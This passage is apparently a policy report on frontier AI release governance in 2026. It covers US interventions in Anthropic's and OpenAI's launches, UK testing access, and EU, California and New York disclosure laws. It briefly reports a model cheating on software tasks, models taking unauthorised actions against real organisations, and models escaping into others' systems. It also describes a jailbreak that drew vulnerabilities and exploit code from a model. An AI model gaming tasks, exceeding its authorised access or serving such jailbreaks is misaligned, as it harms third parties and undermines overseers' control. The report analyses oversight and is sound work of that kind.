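Testers have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since publishing them could help attackers and would let developers train models on the answers. Hiding the procedure from the companies that are supposed to follow it is harder to justify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objected that the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch mistakes. It proposed giving the assessments to federally funded research centres, which have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, but the centres could check the NSA's methods without making them public.

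### Britain's access to American models

Another weakness of UK AISI is that most of the leading models it wants to test belong to American companies. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute early access. This was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

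Later that month, news emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US officials had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, as Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The agreements with Britain could not prevent this because the companies had always offered access voluntarily.

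The US government dropped the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was "very confident" that UK AISI would be able to test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Companies that rely on British tests in their release process have the same reason for caution, because a request from Washington could stop those tests shortly before a launch.

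## How the US government intervened in two releases in 2026

In June 2026, the US government restricted two frontier models that their developers considered safe enough to release. Three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the government ordered it to cut off foreign users, which led the company to withdraw the model entirely. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers at the government's request. Both companies had tested their models and safeguards at length, but officials wanted more assurance than those reviews provided.

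### Fable 5's three days on the market

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms already had access to Mythos models through the programme.

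Before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Its staff, private testers, UK AISI and the US government then spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic concluded that the protection was substantially more effective than that of any earlier model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company expected people to find narrower jailbreaks, so it set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. That way, someone who got slightly past the filters would still be far from anything dangerous.

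At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The ban included foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The Commerce Department acted under export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive goods and technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known time the US had used them for this kind of purpose. Anthropic's statement refers to "national security authorities" but doesn't name a statute. The directive was separate from the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

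Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only orally. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Anthropic's models. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

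Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the reported jailbreak added almost no risk. The results are weaker evidence about what a more skilled attacker could do with the same technique. Anthropic was also defending its own product, and most of the public technical detail comes from the company.

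Anthropic's reviewers had accepted that narrow jailbreaks would occur and had planned to detect and repair them, but the government treated one as sufficient reason to restrict the model. Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard across the industry would essentially stop all new releases. US government testers had taken part in the work before launch, so the case also showed that clearing a model with one group of officials doesn't guarantee that the government won't restrict it later.

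### What Anthropic did to restore access

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick became the most visible official in the dispute. For several weeks, Anthropic had also been working with the Treasury, two White House offices, CAISI and national security agencies while the government developed its policy on frontier models.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but Anthropic knew who its users were, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable. Officials were apparently judging the likely users as well as the model, much as Anthropic had when it reserved Mythos for trusted partners.

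To address the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. The filter therefore closed a gap in Fable 5's safeguards but probably did little to keep attackers from getting that particular ability.

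According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the department's own testers apparently thought highly of safeguards that the department had considered too weak for foreign users. Anthropic did not say when CAISI reached this view, so officials may not have had it when they issued the directive.

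The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* quoted Lutnick's statement that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. It also described a letter in which Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity.

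Anthropic published its own commitments. For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners earlier access to the model and its safeguards. Its staff will work alongside government testers, and it will report significant jailbreaks and provide computing power for government tests. Officials will therefore join the review before a broad release, when engineers can still fix a problem without withdrawing the model from users.

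The dispute had also exposed the lack of a shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting one. Its proposal scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily someone could discover or obtain it.

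The Amazon technique would probably score low on the first two, because weaker models could do the same work and Anthropic considered the bypass narrow. It might score higher on the other two, because as Anthropic understood it, the technique essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which doesn't sound hard to discover or repeat. The overall rating would depend on how the framework combines the four scores, which the June proposal doesn't specify. A common scale would still have made the disagreement between Anthropic and the Commerce Department more specific.

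### GPT-5.6's limited launch

OpenAI was already discussing its next model with the administration when Anthropic suspended Fable 5. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, then asked OpenAI to limit the launch. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

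OpenAI's own reviewers had concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the series, was below the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on a standard AI chip to search for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) acknowledged that tests could not capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools.

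The government's objection to GPT-5.6 was less specific than its objection in Anthropic's case. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic could respond to the Amazon report by blocking the technique, but OpenAI had no single flaw to fix, so it needed to persuade officials that its safeguards as a whole were adequate.

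The limited launch began on 26 June. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and its announcement cites no legal power requiring it to comply. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the company gave the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback. The first users were customers the government had approved, and OpenAI expected to expand the list the following week. This gave officials influence over which businesses could use a new product first, which is a commercial decision as well as a safety one.

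CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, according to Quartz (2026). Gizmodo had described a pause on CAISI's public reports, so outsiders were unlikely to see the results.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Between the two releases, it had planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers and wanted to use customers' feedback to reduce unnecessary refusals. It had also given the uncertainty of its tests as a reason for a phased release. OpenAI did not identify any safeguard that officials wanted changed in its June announcement, so it is hard to separate the effect of the government's request from work OpenAI already intended to do.

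Both interventions focused on people misusing the models for cyberattacks, but the models' own behaviour was also concerning. The Center for AI Safety reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had caught Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. In UK AISI's July evaluations, described earlier, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations and Sol took two, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). UK AISI had given the models internet access and switched off important cyber filters, so the tests don't measure how often customers would encounter such behaviour, but they still show why a review should cover more than jailbreaks.

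### From the June order to the August framework

The government had begun to set up a more regular process before either intervention. President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The order allows the government up to 30 days of access to a model. A draft from May would have allowed up to 90, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

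The order also lets a developer work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will use a model first, which resembles the arrangement for GPT-5.6's first customers. However, the order presents early access mainly as a way to help defenders find and fix weaknesses.

On 3 August, the White House said it had completed the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, White House staff met a wider group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The text still appears to be secret, so most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people familiar with the discussions.

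Nolan reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. It appeared not to cover models with downloadable weights. Companies were reportedly told to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible for review by a mix of administration officials. The government would hold the models in high-security environments, keep detailed access records and limit employees' use.

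Reports differ slightly on timing. Nolan described a review of up to 30 days, as in the order, while Semafor reported that officials were asking companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. If Semafor's wording is exact, officials now expect the full 30 days that the order set as a maximum. Many news reports also count back from the model's public release, but the order counts back from the day a developer shares it with trusted partners. Under the order's wording, a company with a programme like Glasswing would need to involve the government before giving its first outside partners access.

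The reported request for nearly finished models would also change the timetable for internal review. Suppose a company plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and submits it to the government on 1 September. On 20 September, its own testers find a new jailbreak, and engineers retrain a filter to block it. By then, officials have spent 19 days testing a version that won't be released. They could extend the review, check only the new filter or accept the company's word. Without a published procedure, reviewers at companies outside the discussions can't plan for any of these outcomes.

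Nolan thought the reported limits on employees might restrict a company's use of its own unreleased model while the government evaluated it. That would reduce the risk of an accident or theft inside the company, which reviews tied to public release can miss. But without an exemption, internal testers would have to stop looking for flaws during the last month before launch.

### How later releases were handled

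Google gave the government access to a specialised model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before its release in July. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) described this as part of a wider pattern of cooperation that the new framework would probably formalise.

OpenAI did not mention a government review in either of its two main safety accounts of GPT-6 Astra, one from before the launch and one from launch day. The omission doesn't prove there was no review, since the framework includes confidentiality rules. Astra seems an obvious candidate for the government's review because it had reached the Critical threshold, which GPT-5.6 had not.

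OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days, according to its *GPT-6 Astra*. This looks similar to the launch of GPT-5.6, but OpenAI did not say that the government had chosen or approved Astra's first customers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the August framework had replaced June's improvised arrangements or OpenAI had adopted phased release as its own practice.

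The White House did still expect to test new models, as its short-lived request about UK AISI's access showed.

### Who should have the final say

The government's main argument is that a company's release decision can affect people who never agreed to the risk. A model that finds software flaws could help criminals attack a hospital or bank that is not the company's customer. Officials also have classified information about attackers that a company's reviewers lack. They had become more worried since Anthropic warned earlier in the year about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. These are good reasons for officials to see a powerful model early, but whether they should also be able to stop its release is a separate question. The administration was divided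 on this. In May, some officials wanted first access without the power to block a model, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though it objected to how officials treated Fable 5. It wants a statute to grant this power and set out a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI complied with the request on GPT-5.6 but argued that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps useful tools from customers and cyber defenders. Both companies asked for a consistent process that developers could plan around.

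OpenAI had also published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it in detail. One compromise would be to make government evaluation compulsory but leave the release decision to the company. Officials would then learn about a dangerous model in time to warn potential victims, and executives would have to answer for any decision to ignore the officials' findings. Under this system, Fable 5 could have stayed online while Anthropic trained its new filter, which would have been the better outcome if Anthropic was right about the Amazon report. But if the jailbreak had let amateurs attack power grids, a government without a veto could only have asked the company to act.

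In practice, the United States already has something between these two systems. The June order does not authorise a mandatory licence, but it leaves the government's other powers in place, and by 12 June the Commerce Department had shown that it could use one of them to remove a model from the market. A company that receives a voluntary request now has to consider what might happen if it refuses, so officials have more influence than they would if requests were purely voluntary. OpenAI's cooperation came before the action against Anthropic, so fear of a similar order can't fully explain it.

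Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Roytburg and Nolan's publication that the government was creating "a backdoor licensing regime" out of existing powers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the lack of consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Other critics told Roytburg and Nolan that without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour some companies over others. This objection matters even if nobody shows that officials have done so, because a company that suspected favouritism would have no standard it could use to prove it.

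People who disagree about regulation have criticized the August framework for being secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies could not protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about burdensome regulation, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a left-right coalition wanted the White House to publish the framework.

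Secrecy also affects competition. Three large laboratories helped shape the draft, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Smaller companies may benefit if their open models are exempt from review, but customers might prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The exemption would apparently also cover the downloadable Chinese models that worry Washington. A voluntary American process could probably do little about those models, but their availability weakens the case for holding back a closed model with similar abilities.

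Congresswoman Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that outsiders can question the agency's work. This would help accountability, though the agency would still need the intelligence agencies' knowledge of attackers.

The White House has said little in defence of withholding the framework. The order classifies the cyber benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A column in Semafor defended the secrecy more fully, arguing that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the process's real value is giving the government a head start on new offensive and defensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private.

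That could justify keeping some findings secret, but not rules such as those on who decides, what happens when a company changes a safeguard, and how it can challenge a result. If responsible-AI leaders had those rules in advance, they could build the government's requirements into their launch reviews. Anthropic's reviewers learned only after Fable 5 was on the market that a narrow jailbreak could be enough for the government to restrict a model.

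## What the law requires companies to document and file

The White House's framework for reviewing models is secret, but three laws set out publicly what companies must write down and whom they must tell. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws require much of what companies once did voluntarily, such as publishing a safety framework and assessing a model before release, but they leave most of the detailed judgements to the companies.

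### Which models and companies the laws cover

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and count later fine-tuning toward it. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total would therefore face the European duties but not those of either state.

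SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a frontier model and that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers mainly have to publish basic facts about a new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's amended act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same definitions but covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state.

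Both states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

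The second item may not cover, for example, an attack on a power grid in which a criminal directs a model through each step, because a human is overseeing the model. Yet this kind of misuse was the main concern behind the US government's interventions in June.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
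| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Who receives the filings | The AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
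| Who pursues it | The European Commission | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |

The maximum European fine rises with turnover, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. California could fine the same developer at most $1 million per violation. The state fines are small compared with the revenue from a successful model, so the risk of a public lawsuit probably matters more to executives than the fines do.

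### The European Code of Practice

Developers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the models from theft. The Act states these duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice sets out a detailed way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way.

Most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were on the list of signatories the Commission published in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

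A signatory must write a safety and security framework, follow it and give the AI Office a copy. The framework must include the company's criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, the company may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable by those criteria. If it does not, it must add safeguards and reassess the model, restrict the model, or keep it off the market.

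This resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic removed from its own policy in February 2026. However, each signatory writes its own criteria, so a company with lenient criteria could release a model that a stricter competitor would have to hold back. The AI Office can challenge weak criteria, but only after its staff have read them and judged the risk differently.

The company must also send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it places the model on the EU market. The report covers why the company considers the risks acceptable, what could make that reasoning fail, and how the company decided to go ahead. The account of the decision could give regulators information that outsiders cannot get, such as what part OpenAI's safety committee played in releasing Astra. A company acting in good faith can send an interim report first and take up to 15 more business days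 to complete the full one, so Europeans may be using a model before regulators have the full report.

Commitment 8 deals with the people behind the decision. Signatories must assign four responsibilities across the levels of the company, from the board to the operational teams:

- **Oversight** of how the company assesses and reduces risk, for example by a board committee.
- **Ownership** of the risks, by executives such as the head of research.
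- **Support and monitoring**, by an executive such as a chief risk officer.
- **Assurance** that the process works, for example by internal auditors.

The Code presumes that a company has met this commitment if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. Jared Kaplan is both Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief science officer, which creates the conflict of interest that the Code's drafters clearly saw. Anthropic could give the monitoring role to someone else for European purposes, or argue that its arrangement works as well, since meeting those conditions is only one way to comply.

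### What SB 53 requires at release and between releases

California requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, and how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. A company only has to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk. The law does not set a particular standard for any of these topics, as the California State Assembly pointed out in an analysis.

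Most of the law's force comes from a different clause, which allows penalties for companies that fail to follow their own frameworks. A voluntary promise becomes enforceable once a company includes it in its framework. That should discourage companies from ignoring their frameworks, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to write vaguely. They might replace "we will test every model for biological risk before release" with "we assess biological risk as appropriate" because the second promise is almost impossible to break.

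Companies can also change their frameworks, and they have 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. A company that drops a required test from its framework on 1 March and releases a model on 5 March could wait until 31 March to publish the new framework, although it would still have to describe its risk assessments truthfully on release day.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required safeguards subject to outside audit and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to another analysis by the California State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 requires disclosure instead of imposing a ban, so a company can still release a model that poses a large risk if it describes the risk honestly and follows a framework that permits the release.

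The main disclosure is a transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. They can put all this in a system card, so the duty adds little work for companies that already publish detailed ones.

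When a company must publish the report depends on how the law defines deployment. Giving a model to selected customers to use counts as deployment, even if the public cannot use it yet, so a programme like Anthropic's Project Glasswing would normally trigger the report. There is an exception for giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it or help develop it, which means a company can send a model to CAISI without publishing anything.

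A company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, but it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. They are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. These summaries are one of the few ways a government routinely learns about risks from unreleased models, which may be more capable than anything on sale. But officials receive only a summary, and the law gives them no power to inspect the model.

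SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about their compliance with their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception could decide a case where a company reported that a filter was working and later discovered it was off. A prosecutor would need to ask what the company had checked before it published the claim.

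Companies may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

### What New York adds

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the last days of 2025, after late negotiations over its terms. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). They replaced the original text with one that closely follows SB 53. The final version does not require third-party audits and sets lower fines than the first proposal, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

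A company that meets California's requirements already meets most of New York's. Its framework must cover the same ten topics in both states, but New York requires the company to describe them "in detail". The transparency reports are the same. Both states set a default schedule of every three months for summaries of internal risk. To use a different schedule, a company needs the New York office's agreement, but in California it only has to tell the state.

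The largest addition is a disclosure statement. From January, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement names the company's major owners and three people who can answer official questions. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners.

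The act does not let the office reject a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous, so filing one is not the same as getting a licence. The penalty for not filing is light, at $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of costs. A company that ignored the rule for a year would owe $365,000 plus any unpaid share.

The office's power to write further rules could matter more. It may consider new reporting and publication requirements, including requiring companies to send it their safety frameworks. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who introduced the amendments, has also proposed requiring the office to set minimum standards for frameworks, to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. That bill was in committee in May 2026, according to Legilist's *S 10456* (2026). The bill would fill the largest gap in both state laws, which let a company comply with a weak framework as easily as with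 a strong one.

### How companies organise their compliance

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is both the framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary of the framework that the EU's Code requires. OpenAI's American operating company is responsible for compliance in California, and the Irish subsidiary is responsible in the EU.

The document covers more than OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI dropped persuasion from that framework in 2025, but the Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore includes manipulation in the legal document, but calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers to monitor for manipulation after release. European law has not yet led to a test that could delay a launch.

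The legal document is also relevant to the gap that Astra exposed in the Preparedness Framework. In it, OpenAI reports that, as a precaution, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. It gives this as an example of past practice and does not promise to do the same every time.

Anthropic keeps its legal duties out of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, and Anthropic covers statutory definitions such as California's in separate compliance frameworks. This lets the company set ambitious plans in its policy with less risk that a missed goal becomes a violation. But readers have to compare the documents to learn which promises the state can enforce. For example, the rule that both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve a Risk Report may be enforceable only if Anthropic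 repeats it in the compliance framework.

Even a voluntary policy is partly subject to the law. California bans developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk anywhere, including in a Risk Report or a blog post. Anthropic may abandon a voluntary goal, but it cannot knowingly claim to have met one that it missed.

Microsoft took a third approach and fitted its existing framework to the laws. As described earlier, it screens every model that falls under any of the three. In the change log of its February 2026 revision, Microsoft lists the final Code and the two state laws as the background to the update. The revision added manipulation and loss of control to the framework, matched its scope to the laws and changed how often Microsoft updates it. Natasha Crampton, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, must review any change before Microsoft adopts it.

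These revisions are good evidence that regulation changes what companies say they will assess, but weaker evidence that it changes what they release, since neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has set firm thresholds for manipulation.

### A release calendar for one model

A hypothetical large American developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2027. It operates in California and New York, has signed the Code and has already published its framework. It has also filed the disclosure statement that New York requires before it can develop the model there.

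| Date in 2027 | What happens | What is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The company commits to a training run that will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | A notification, by 18 January | European Commission |
| 1 March | Staff begin using an early version | Nothing on the day | – |
| 31 March | The quarter ends | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The California and New York offices |
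| 10 May | Outside evaluators test the model | Nothing, since this is not deployment | – |
| 1 June | Selected American customers get access | A transparency report | The public |
| 22 June | The company releases the model generally, including in the EU | A Model Report | AI Office |
| 30 June | The next quarter ends | A second summary on internal use | The California and New York offices |
| 15 July | The company makes a material change to its framework | The new text and the reasons, by 14 August | The public; the AI Office also needs the update |
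| 22 December | Six months have passed since the European release | A decision on whether the Model Report needs an update | AI Office, if it does |

The company must send the first notification within two weeks of knowing that its training run will cross the threshold, which is before it has a model to test. From then until June, the only scheduled filing about the risks is the March summary for the states. If the company finished assessing an alarming result on 2 April, the summary covering it would not normally be due until the end of June, when customers would already have the model.

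The phased release also separates the American and European deadlines. American customers start using the model on 1 June, but the company has until 22 June to send its report to the AI Office. If it files an interim report first, the full version could arrive as late as 13 July, six weeks after the first customers start using the model. A company that wanted regulators' comments in time to act on them would have to send its drafts early, which none of the three laws requires.

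After release, OpenAI checks every six months whether to update the Model Reports on its most capable models. It does not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. A serious incident or a material change in the risk can require an earlier update. Incident reports have separate deadlines, and New York's is much shorter than California's.

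### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office had a year of informal contact with developers before it could enforce the rules. It still prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff question a company about its methods and suggest improvements. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that if these fail, the office's formal powers include demanding information, evaluating a model directly, requiring safeguards, and restricting or recalling the model. Companies can face fines for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained.

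The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining these powers. The requests went to dozens of companies (Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026)) and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on how they assess and reduce it.

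On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously mentioned recall, its strongest power, in connection with particular incidents.

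In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-in at Hugging Face, described earlier, and a separate incident in which one of Anthropic's models got into the systems of three other organisations without permission. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the two companies had volunteered some documents, but the AI Office considered these inadequate and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that the office had asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, but she did not name the companies. A request for information is not a finding that either company broke the law.

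The case may depend on whether the AI Act covers tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this means the AI Office has no authority over the incidents. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, which are quite unlike an accidental escape.

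The Commission can reasonably answer that the Act also requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, and that this duty would mean little if it began only on release day. Under the lawyers' reading, regulators could not act on some of the most serious incidents so far, because the models escaped before their developers sold them.

### An alleged breach in California

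In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High risk for cyberattacks. The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, which the company had not put in place.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It considered the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and the ability to work autonomously for long periods.

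Both sides were arguing about a sentence that OpenAI had written, and such disputes are likely to be common under a law that enforces companies' own promises. If an ambiguous sentence can excuse a company, other companies have little reason to write clear ones. A court could discourage this by interpreting unclear promises in ways that disfavor the company that wrote them, but only the attorney general can bring a case, and outsiders can do little more than publish their complaints.

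### Whether a regulator can stop a release beforehand

None of the three laws requires a regulator to approve a model before release. SB 53 lets California seek a penalty after a violation, but not order a company to delay a release. New York can penalise a company that operates without a disclosure statement, but cannot withhold permission on safety grounds.

The EU comes closest. A signatory of the Code has to hold back a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, and the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model if it disagrees with the company's judgement. The Commission is likely to act after release, since the Model Report may arrive only on the day the model goes on sale. The threat of a recall could still delay a launch, because a company that expects one may prefer to resolve the disagreement first or release in Europe later.

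The US government used export controls to force Fable 5 off the market. The AI Office has a statute designed for frontier models and much clearer grounds for using it than the US had for using export controls, but it usually starts with a dialogue and a request for documents. This gives a company a fairer chance to answer, but it leaves a dangerous model available during the exchange.

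## How incidents after release reach reviewers and regulators

Regulators who act mainly after a release need to hear quickly when something goes wrong. A company's reviewers also need to know, because a failure in one product may call for a new test or safeguard in the next.

### From a report to a new safeguard at Microsoft

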